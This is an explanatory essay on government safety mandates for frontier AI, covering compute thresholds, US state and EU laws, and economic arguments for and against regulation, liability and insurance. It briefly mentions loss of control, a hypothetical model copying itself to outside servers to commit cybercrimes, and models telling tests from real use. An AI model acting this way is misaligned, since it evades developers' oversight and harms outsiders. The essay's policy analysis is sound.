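# Mandatory safety standards for advanced AI: what governments could require, and the arguments for and against

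## What a safety mandate can require

Mandatory safety standards for advanced AI, or safety mandates, are laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to test, document or limit those models, or submit them for review, because of the harm the models could cause. A developer is the company that trains a model, not the many firms that build products on it.

Such laws are recent. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of very large models to report to the government. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes this as the first rule to apply above a set amount of training computation. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws. But most of what developers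 did about severe risks was still voluntary in February 2026, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which drew on advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

Supporters of mandates argue that the market alone supplies too little safety. Opponents reply that mandates slow innovation, that governments cannot enforce them, or that the rules end up serving the companies they regulate. The strength of these objections depends largely on what a mandate requires. Safety mandates vary widely, from making a company post a document on its website to making it wait for a licence.

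### The harms in view

Legislators have mostly focused on the same few harms. One is biological misuse, where a model gives someone the expert help they would need to make a weapon (laws usually add chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons). Bengio and colleagues report that several companies put extra safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Failing to rule out such help is weaker evidence than showing that a model can provide it.

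The evidence is more direct for cyber misuse, because the companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations. The remaining harm is loss of control, in which a model acts in ways its developer did not authorise and cannot readily stop.

"Catastrophic risk" is the usual legal label for the most severe harms, and each law sets its own figures. California's definition covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and notes that the EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. A developer selling in Europe therefore has to look for more kinds of harm than one selling only in the United States.

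### Which models and which companies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. This definition works badly in a statute, because a company needs to know before it starts training a model whether the law will apply. Legislators therefore mostly define frontier models by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares measuring compute to counting how often the beads move on an abacus.

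Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and refers to the total performed rather than the number per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. The threshold in most American laws is 10^26 FLOP. Reaching it would take roughly 10,000 A100s running at full speed for a year, and real training runs never sustain full speed.

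The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act, offers developers two ways to do the sum. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed the chips achieve. Training one image model took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second. If U was 50%, the training used about 10^23 FLOP.

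The second starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The number of operations (FLOP) needed to train a model is roughly six times its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training. The six approximates the operations per parameter as each token goes forward through the model and a correction comes back. Training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with a trillion parameters would cross the American threshold of 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens. The EU's thresholds are lower, with basic paperwork required from around 10^23 and the serious duties from 10^25.

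Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter for deciding which developers to examine, not as a measure of danger. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. Cutting it generally makes the model worse, which discourages developers from doing so to avoid scrutiny. Tests of the model itself would then determine which safeguards it needs. Companies' own safety plans already choose safeguards in roughly this way. Their most common trigger is a capability threshold, a defined ability that calls for stronger protection, according to the *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

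Training compute has become a worse filter. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1, from September 2024. Much of its capability came from reinforcement learning after the main training run and from extra computation when answering, which no count of training operations includes. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Earlier that year, Heim and Koessler had argued for leaving fine-tuning out of the count because it usually added only about 1% to training compute. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan were citing industry estimates that training after the main run accounted for 10 to 20% of the total compute.

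California and the EU both count that later work, which partly solves the problem. The Commission also counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away. But when a developer distils a large "parent" model by training a smaller one to imitate it, the Commission does not count the computation used to train the parent. Small, capable models can therefore fall below the threshold, though the Commission can still designate one individually.

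A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking about eighteen, based on outside estimates that CSIS cites. Training the largest models costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, so a compute threshold automatically exempts small developers, but fewer of them will be exempt as computing gets cheaper.

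This is why several legislatures have added a revenue threshold. Under California's SB 53, a developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations has light duties, and it has heavier ones if its corporate group also took in more than $500 million the year before. The legislature's stated aim was to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York adopted the same two thresholds. A Utah bill that included them died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The venture capital firm a16z, which has an obvious interest because it invests in start-ups, argues for a revenue test in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*.

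A revenue threshold would also exempt a laboratory from the heavy duties if it had billions from investors but nothing yet to sell, however capable its model was. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on annual spending on AI research and development, for example $1 billion, which would cover such a laboratory. A spending trigger would not address dangerous models from companies well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer to that problem.

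### From a published plan to an order to stop

Once a developer is in scope, the law can demand very little or a great deal. In rough order of weight, a government can make it:

1. Publish a safety framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. California requires this of large developers, and requires them to follow the plan.
2. Test the model and report the results. Large developers in California must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.
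3. Report incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
4. Meet a fixed standard. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying models that posed too high a risk, and lawmakers took that out.
5. Undergo an outside audit. Illinois will require one every year from 2028.
6. Obtain approval before release. Nuclear plants need an operating licence for each site, and in 2023 OpenAI openly favoured licences for powerful models.
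7. Obey an order to stop. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to call for a model's recall from the market.

The order is rough. An audit that only checks whether a company followed its own plan may burden the company less than a strict standard would, and a power to stop a model burdens nobody until an official uses it. The decision that a model is safe enough belongs to the developer at the top of the list and shifts to others further down.

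All nine of the schemes CSIS compared include four duties: write a framework, publish it, assess the risks, and reduce them. The schemes agree much less on other duties. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models, but newer US state bills have dropped that requirement.

### Passing, failing and paying

A law can require developers to test a model without setting a pass mark. For example, a developer might have to measure how much its model helps a novice grow a dangerous pathogen and publish the result, but could then release the model regardless. A safety standard would prohibit release if the result was bad enough.

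SB 53 falls between the two because the developer sets its own standard. The company defines the thresholds at which a capability becomes a catastrophic risk, and the law then requires it to follow its published framework. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is to some extent a loophole, but a decent argument for it is that nobody yet knows where the thresholds should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the dangerous properties of models still too unclear and contested to serve as a legal trigger, and think the chief task of regulation for now is to produce evidence. Thresholds fixed in law would also depend on tests that are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

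A government can set a performance standard, which specifies the result a developer must achieve, or a design standard, which specifies the method. The Commission's rule on counting compute is a performance standard, since developers may use any method provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The stakes are higher in security, where a law could require developers to prevent the theft of a model's parameters by whatever means they choose, or require them to keep the parameters on machines with no internet connection.

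Performance standards let engineers find a cheaper way to comply, but they require someone to measure the result, and with catastrophic risk often nobody can. Design standards are easier to inspect, but they go out of date, and a company can comply fully with one and still be dangerous. For example, one option Ball and Ramakrishnan list is a duty to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board. An inspector could quickly confirm the appointment without learning anything about the model.

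The EU has tried to combine broad legal duties with specific methods. The AI Act sets out the duties, and a code of practice describes ways to meet them. Developers may use other methods, but the Commission expects them to explain how those methods satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. It also warns that developers who do so may face more requests for information.

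All these rules apply before anyone gets hurt, while liability, the duty to pay compensation, applies afterwards. A developer that skips a mandatory test has broken the law even if its model proves harmless, but under liability alone it owes nothing until harm occurs and a court holds it responsible. A single law can include both kinds of rule. SB 1047 would have required safety plans in advance and let the state's attorney general seek damages if a developer's lack of care led to a disaster.

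### Where the duties bind in December 2026

Binding duties exist in the European Union, China and a few American states. The EU's have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. China requires tests before some AI services open to the public. California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's follows in January 2027, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, who also lists the Illinois audits and a narrower Connecticut law on whistleblowers and internal risk reporting. There is no equivalent federal law. The Trump administration relies on voluntary arrangements and has so far tried to override state laws through executive action, not statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy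 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The leading proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would apply above the same threshold as California's law, 10^26 operations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, with Democrats due to control both chambers from January.

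## Why developers may spend too little on safety

Developers have commercial reasons to make their models safe. Customers avoid products that fail, and a public disaster would hurt the company behind it. The economic argument for mandates is that these reasons are too weak where the harm is most severe, so a company pursuing profit spends too little on safety.

Economists say a company takes the right amount of care when the last dollar it spends on precautions prevents a dollar of expected harm to anyone. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout lists the ways real companies take less care than this or, occasionally, more. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so readers have reason to be cautious about the article's enthusiasm for insurance. The list is based mostly on economic theory, with only a brief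 look at evidence from real industries.

### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. If a criminal pays for access to a model and uses it to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital bears the damage, though it had no part in the sale. Bengio and colleagues give the example of intimate images that people generate without the subject's consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that the price of the AI system doesn't include.

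Courts could in principle make developers bear the cost by ordering them to pay compensation. If courts did this perfectly, the externality would disappear. Bengio and colleagues list several reasons to doubt that they will. A victim may be unable to trace the harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. Responsibility may also be split between the developer, the firm that built an application on the model, the firm that deployed it and the user. Developers have the least incentive to prevent harm that is spread across many people, arrives late or is hard to trace.

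A developer's incentive to prevent an accident depends a lot on who would be hurt. Trout separates product accidents, which hurt customers, from non-product accidents, which hurt everyone else. An AI coding agent that introduces a bug and shuts down its buyer's systems has caused a product accident. A model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits cybercrimes has caused a non-product accident. Customers can respond by canceling the contract or demanding a lower price next year, but outsiders can't. Most victims of the catastrophes that legislators have in mind, such as an epidemic from an engineered pathogen, would be outsiders, and many might live in other countries.

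### Research that rivals can copy

A developer that finds a better way to stop its model from helping with weapons pays for all the research, but once it publishes the method, its rivals can use it for free. Suppose a method costs $30 million to develop and would be worth $10 million to each of ten developers. Together they would gain $100 million, but no single developer would spend $30 million to gain $10 million.

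Competition can make this worse. Safety research costs a company roughly the same however many customers it has. According to studies that Trout reviews, when more companies divide a market, each has fewer sales to spread that cost over and so less reason to do the research. American car insurers partly solved a similar problem by jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and rates vehicles for crashworthiness. A few large insurers could agree to fund it far more easily than millions of drivers could.

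There are few frontier developers, so they too should find it fairly easy to share costs. Once the research exists, society benefits when other companies copy it. This mechanism therefore supports public or joint funding of research more than it supports a legal duty on each company.

### Safety that buyers cannot see

Buyers can compare AI models on price, speed and test scores, but safety is much harder to compare. In most economic models of product safety, the less buyers can tell about a product's safety, the further the company's care falls below the right level, because it gains few sales from improvements that buyers don't notice.

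There is some direct evidence that buyers can tell little about how safe an AI model is. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the others on standard tests. A buyer who chose by test score would have missed the difference. In a separate medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

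Outsiders cannot easily check how safe an AI system is. Companies limit what they reveal about training data, sometimes for good reasons such as security, and few researchers could afford to build a comparable model to study. Some of the most capable systems are available only to the developer's own staff.

Developers know more than their customers about how safe their models are, but their knowledge is also limited. Researchers still cannot give firm numerical assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Requiring developers to disclose what they know would therefore help buyers only with the risks that developers themselves understand.

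### Accidents too large to pay for

A company is judgment-proof when it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Once an accident is large enough to bankrupt the company, any further damage costs its owners nothing, so they have no financial reason to prevent it.

In a hypothetical example, a developer is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing a $20 billion accident. Extra safeguards would cost $50 million and cut the chance to 0.5%. The developer can lose at most $5 billion, because that is all it has.

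Gain to society: 0.5% × $20 billion = $100 million

Gain to the developer: 0.5% × $5 billion = $25 million

Suppose a set of safeguards would benefit society by twice what they cost, but the developer would gain only half of what it spent on them. The developer would not buy them, even if it understood the risk perfectly and expected the courts to take everything it owned if harm occurred.

The developer would need at least $10 billion at stake to break even. A company with $20 billion would buy the safeguards unless it thought victims had less than an even chance of winning in court, because its expected payout would then fall below $10 billion. Uncertain liability and limited assets therefore make each other worse. Expecting a government bailout has a similar effect, since it also caps what the owners can lose.

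The gap also widens with the size of the accident. If the possible damage were $200 billion, the safeguards would be worth $1 billion to society but still only $25 million to the developer. As Trout notes, the problem arises for a company with large assets only with very large catastrophes, but those are the accidents that frontier safety laws address.

One theoretical objection to this reasoning is that the possibility of bankruptcy makes precautions slightly cheaper for a company than they look. If an accident bankrupts the company, it would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, partly to its victims. In the example, the discount is 0.5% of $50 million, or $250,000, which is too little to change the result. The objection hardly matters unless accidents are frequent.

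Economists have measured this effect in other industries. Trout cites studies of environmental hazards, including the economist Judson Boomhower's study of drilling, as strong evidence that companies with little to lose take less care and that compulsory insurance can help. Nobody can yet run the same test on AI developers, because AI catastrophes are still mostly a future risk. Developers probably couldn't do the example's calculation for a real model either. Bengio and colleagues report that companies' safety frameworks typically set no numerical limits on risk, unlike those in aviation and nuclear power. The example therefore indicates which way developers are likely to err, but nobody knows by how much.

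### A race to be first

A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Governments face a similar problem when they see AI as strategically important and suspect that other countries will not slow down.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The model has these variables:

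- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which falls at random anywhere between 0 and µ.
- s is the team's level of precaution, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it minds a disaster).

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, where c is its skill and s is its level of precautions. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Skill mostly decides the race when µ, the maximum possible skill, is large, but a team can gain a lot by taking risks when µ is small.

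The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose a team trims its precautions by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the gain is εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and those wins have now become more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives:

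s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − s, and it rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them.

Which teams take risks depends on what they know about each other's capability. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to compensate. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. The following table applies the model's formulas to a race with maximum enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2.

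| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, it is always safest for teams to know nothing about themselves or each other. Which of the other two cases is less safe depends on the settings. With low enmity and a small µ, it can be safer for teams to know about each other than to know only about themselves.

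More teams usually mean more danger. The one exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Extra teams can then reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

The result on knowledge is only a weak objection to laws that make developers publish test results. Rivals could use those results to see how far ahead or behind they are, but frontier developers already sell their models to the public, so rivals can measure most of the models' capabilities themselves.

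A law that binds every team could make them all better off. When the five teams know nothing about capability, each sets s at 0.4 and wins a fifth of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.08. If a law forced all five to take full precautions, each would still win a fifth of the time, but its expected payoff would rise to 0.2. No team would take full precautions alone, so a developer could sincerely ask for regulation while cutting corners in the meantime. The argument fails if the law doesn't cover some of the teams, because they could then win more often by taking the risks that the others had given up.

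These results are all proofs about an imaginary race and are not based on data. In the model, the first team to finish wins the only prize, and precautions only slow a team down. Real developers have been selling competing AI models for years, and a safer product may attract customers, which would weaken the case for a mandate.

### Where the market rewards safety

Customers who understand a product's dangers will pay less for it, so its maker bears some of the cost of accidents through the price, even if nobody sues. The legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue on these grounds that market forces can partly or wholly replace product liability. Where rival products are close substitutes, companies may even spend too much on safety, since each improvement takes sales from a rival. Reputation can help when customers misjudge the risks. According to Trout, the measured effects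 in other industries are mixed, and in some, greater liability did little or nothing to make products safer.

Insurers can help too. An insurer loses money if a product it covers turns out to be dangerous, so buyers have some reason to trust its assessment.

These incentives work best for product accidents. Trout compares a serious AI accident to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, because it would also hurt the whole industry's reputation. The developer that caused the accident would bear only part of that loss. Because of this externality, developers have too little reason to prevent such accidents.

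Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a model to argue that markets can encourage investment in safety. In the model, one company provides an AI model to several competing client firms, for example travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot lowers each agency's costs but occasionally gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, which damages the agency's reputation. The provider suffers no direct loss from these accidents.

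The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer.
2. The provider bargains with each client over the fee.
3. Each client decides how much to spend on further safety training of its own.
4. The clients choose how much to produce and compete for customers.

Safety comes from data. More safety training means fewer accidents, but each extra batch of data helps less than the one before. A client's cost for each unit it produces is:

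cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the client's own safety data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data carry over to the client's business. β sets how quickly extra data reduce accidents, b is the size of the penalty for too little training, and a is the cost that remains no matter how much training anyone does.

Client firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A client that has fewer accidents has lower costs and wins business from its rivals. The client counts that business as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from the transfer. Even if consumers' benefits from cheaper products also count, clients may still overspend when there are enough of them and their products are similar enough. On Tsoy's scale of similarity from 0 to 1, this takes at least eight clients at 0.5 and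 at least three at 0.9.

However, more competition also cuts the clients' profits, which reduces the return on any investment. In some ranges of the model, adding clients or making their products more alike therefore lowers the total amount of safety.

The provider has the opposite problem. Its safety work benefits every client at once, but because clients bargain over fees, it pays the full cost and recovers only part of the gain through higher fees. Suppose fees are fixed subscriptions, the provider captures half the gain in bargaining, ρ is 0.5 and the clients are also doing some safety training. The formulas then imply that the provider invests about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The clients would all be better off paying it to do more, but they negotiate fees separately, so no such deal is made. The model does not always predict underinvestment, since with enough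 clients the provider may do so much that the clients stop investing altogether.

Tsoy then adds a legal minimum. A minimum for the clients' finished products has no effect unless it exceeds what they already do, in which case the clients do more and the provider does no less. A minimum for the provider's model never reduces total safety, but raises it only if the minimum is high enough that clients stop their own safety training altogether. Below that level, clients cut their training by enough to offset the provider's extra work, and total safety stays the same. Even when safety does not change, a moderate minimum raises the industry's total profit, because the provider does once what every client would otherwise pay for separately.

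A strict minimum is riskier because it reduces profits, which may lead clients to give up on AI and the provider to leave the market. Using an earlier model, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found that weak regulation could make products less safe. Tsoy does not find this, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of competition and bargaining.

The results hold under some changes to the set-up. Adding more providers lowers the fees but does not change safety spending, provided clients cannot switch too easily. Moving some of the clients' legal liability to the provider changes only the fees, which the provider raises to cover the added liability. If clients use a freely downloadable model instead, total safety is generally lower, because no provider is improving the model for all of them.

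Opponents of mandates can fairly use this model to argue against rules for ordinary faults, such as toxic language or bad advice, at least where the rules apply to firms that build products. The model is less helpful to them on frontier models, because frontier safety laws regulate the provider, which is the company that may do too little. More importantly, Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk. The formula assumes that accidents decline smoothly as training data increase, and a rare disaster might not follow that pattern.

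The results also depend on the assumptions that the clients are identical, that AI does not drive any of them out of business, and that regulators enforce the minimum perfectly. The main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. Counting that harm often strengthens the case for more safety, but not always, because cheaper products sell in larger numbers and so create more opportunities for accidents.

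### How fast to adopt a risky technology

A developer may also have too little reason to wait. Even heavy spending on safety cannot remove a danger that nobody has discovered yet, and sometimes the only way to discover one is to wait.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) examines how quickly an economy should switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but might turn out to be disastrous. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. If a disaster does come, some industries that have switched will be unable to go back. The paper gives the example of schools that become dependent on chatbots and then discover that students are learning less.

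An industry should switch when:

yearly gain from switching > p × r × q × L

In this simplified notation, p is the current probability that the technology will eventually cause a disaster. If it will, r is the chance that the disaster strikes in a given year. q is the chance that the industry will then be stuck with the technology, and L is the total future loss if it is. In the paper's example, p starts at 20%, r is 5% and q is 50%, so an industry should switch only if the yearly gain exceeds 0.5% of L. After 20 years without a disaster, p has fallen to about 8%, and the yearly gain needs to exceed only about 0.2% of L.

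The best path is therefore to switch gradually, starting with the least dangerous industries and speeding up as confidence grows. In the illustration, every industry switches in about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%.

Adoption takes almost 60 years in the model if the new technology grows at 3.8%. Surprisingly, faster growth justifies slower adoption. The model assumes that a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the potential loss grows faster too. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices less of them.

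In the model, private firms adopt AI too early because they count only the damage they themselves would suffer. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great harm to democracy, and so adopt AI early where society would want it to wait.

The figures of 40 and 60 years rest on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman set the chance of disaster at 20%, double the median answer in a survey of AI researchers about existential risk, and assumed damages of one to five times an industry's output. They also leave out risk aversion, the usual reason for caution, so their case for going slowly does not depend on it.

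The most questionable assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people mostly learn by using it, some early adoption is valuable. The authors acknowledge this, and they also accept that faster adoption could be right if regulation can prevent misuse. The model is about the use of AI across the economy, not developers' safety budgets, so it supports restrictions on risky uses more directly than it supports a testing requirement for frontier models.

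### What researchers have measured

Showing that a developer spends too little on safety requires knowing how much it spends and how much harm the last dollar prevented. Neither figure is available for frontier developers. Bengio and colleagues report that evidence on how well current safety practices work is limited, largely because there is little incident reporting or monitoring. There are no standardised outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. One study found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Weak incentives could explain this, but so could vague promises or difficult engineering.

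The shortage of measurements is a problem for both sides, because anyone who claims that reputation already makes developers careful enough needs the same two figures. The proofs that favour the market hold only if buyers can see the danger or accidents are small and frequent. The argument that developers spend too little on preventing catastrophes needs fewer assumptions. It requires only that most of the victims are outsiders and that the damage could exceed what the developer can pay.

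Mandatory reporting may eventually provide better evidence, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to assess the new requirements' effects in detail.

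## Safety rules compared with liability, insurance and taxes

Even if developers spend too little on safety, a safety mandate may not be the best remedy. A government could instead let victims sue for compensation, make developers buy insurance, or tax risky models. All of these let the developer decide which precautions are worth taking.

### Four tests

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984), the legal economist Shavell set out four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

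Liability has an advantage when companies know more than the government, because it lets the company that understands the risk decide how much care to take. Developers know more about their own models, but they don't understand the risks well either, so this favours liability only weakly. A regulator may also know things they don't. A government with classified research on pathogens, for example, may be better at judging which of a model's answers would help someone build a weapon.

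Developers' limited ability to pay damages is a reason to prefer rules to liability where the harm could be catastrophic. A developer that could not pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent one, but a rule applies regardless of the developer's assets. A large developer can pay for ordinary harms, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files, so ability to pay is no reason to prefer a rule for those.

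Victims are less likely to sue when they cannot trace the harm to its source. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice may never learn which model produced it. This strengthens the case for safety rules more for misuse than for accidents where the customer knows whose product failed. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that courts can partly make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages. If only one victim in four would win compensation, setting damages at four times the harm makes the company's expected payment equal the harm. This works only if the company can pay the larger sum.

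Liability should in principle cost less to administer than regulation, because lawsuits cost nothing until someone gets hurt, while a regulator needs staff every year. But lawsuits are expensive when they happen, and Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Liability saves the most money where a regulator would have to inspect millions of people, such as drivers. Only a few companies train frontier models, so this advantage should not count for much.

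Shavell concluded that lawsuits are appropriate for the typical accident, but that activities posing serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. By the same criteria, frontier AI needs rules for catastrophes and untraceable misuse, and liability can handle most other harms.

### Using rules and lawsuits together

A government can also use both. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compares the options mathematically. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society wants the company to minimise:

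x + p(x) × h

Under liability, the company instead minimises:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that victims sue, and y is what the company owns. The company pays the smaller of h and y, because it cannot pay more than it owns. The regulator knows how dangerous companies are on average but cannot tell which ones are more dangerous, so it sets the same minimum standard for all of them.

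Suppose two developers can each cut the chance of an accident to 1 in x by spending $x million. An accident would cause $900 million in damage at one developer and $10 billion at the other, and victims sue 64% of the time. The formulas give these results, in millions of dollars. The last column adds both developers' spending to the harm they can expect to cause.

| Policy | Safer developer spends | More dangerous developer spends | Total cost to society |
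|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal care | 30 | 100 | 260 |
| Liability alone | 24 | 80 | 267 |
| Minimum standard alone | 74 | 74 | 295 |
| Both | 30 | 80 | 265 |
| Liability alone, if each developer owns $2.5 billion | 24 | 40 | 352 |
| Both, if each developer owns $2.5 billion | 74 | 74 | 295 |

When developers can pay damages, combining a safety standard with liability is best. The regulator can set a low standard of 30 to correct the safer developer's level of precaution, because fear of lawsuits already makes the more dangerous developer do much more than that. If the developers own only $2.5 billion, liability has much less effect on the more dangerous one. The best standard then goes back up to 74, and liability adds no benefit.

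For catastrophes whose damage would far exceed a developer's assets, the rule therefore provides nearly all the incentive to take precautions. For smaller harms, liability lets the government set a less strict rule. Shavell shows in an extension of the model that a standard can also help if developers underestimate a danger that the regulator understands.

### Making liability stronger

Courts apply two main kinds of liability. Under negligence, which is more common, a company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Under strict liability, which courts mostly reserve for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives, it pays for any harm it causes.

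There is a decent case for strict liability for frontier developers. To decide whether a developer was negligent, a court would have to work out how much testing was enough, with little settled practice for comparison. If courts often get this wrong, companies may overspend on precautions to avoid blame. Negligence also does little to limit how many risky models a company releases, because a developer that tested every model properly would owe nothing.

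Even strict liability cannot make a developer pay more than it owns, or pay anyone if a disaster leaves nobody able to bring a lawsuit. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation, to deal with harm that courts could never compensate. Courts would have to award these damages in smaller cases, based on the risk of a much worse disaster, because they could not collect the money after the worst disaster.

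Suppose a certain kind of failure usually does $10 million of damage, but one time in a thousand it does $20 billion. The developer could pay only $5 billion of that. If courts spread the unpaid $15 billion over the other 999 cases, they would add about $15 million to the damages in each. The developer would pay $25 million after a small accident instead of $10 million, and its expected payment would then match the expected harm.

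However, the court would need to know that the chance of disaster was one in a thousand, and nobody knows such figures for frontier AI. The small accidents would also have to come before the large one. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the extra charge would be about $10 billion per small accident, more than this developer owns. Punitive damages are therefore most useful for dangers that produce frequent, modest accidents first.

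### Making developers buy insurance

Insurance can put more money at stake than a developer has. In the earlier example, the developer did not buy $50 million of safeguards against a $20 billion accident because it could lose only $5 billion. An insurer that covered the full $20 billion would save $100 million on average if the developer bought the safeguards. The insurer could lower the premium by that amount in return, and the developer would buy the safeguards because they cost less than the discount.

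Insurance encourages developers to adopt safeguards only if the insurer can tell whether they are in place. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the developer has even less reason to be careful because someone else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout asks when insurers do enough to outweigh this problem. They can charge careless customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them or leave them to pay part of each loss. Insurers in other industries have enforced safety codes and funded research, but some have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information.

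According to Trout, insurers add little when losses are small or accidents hurt customers. They could help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, partly because overconfident founders may underestimate the risk, but policies typically exclude these. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also point to recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

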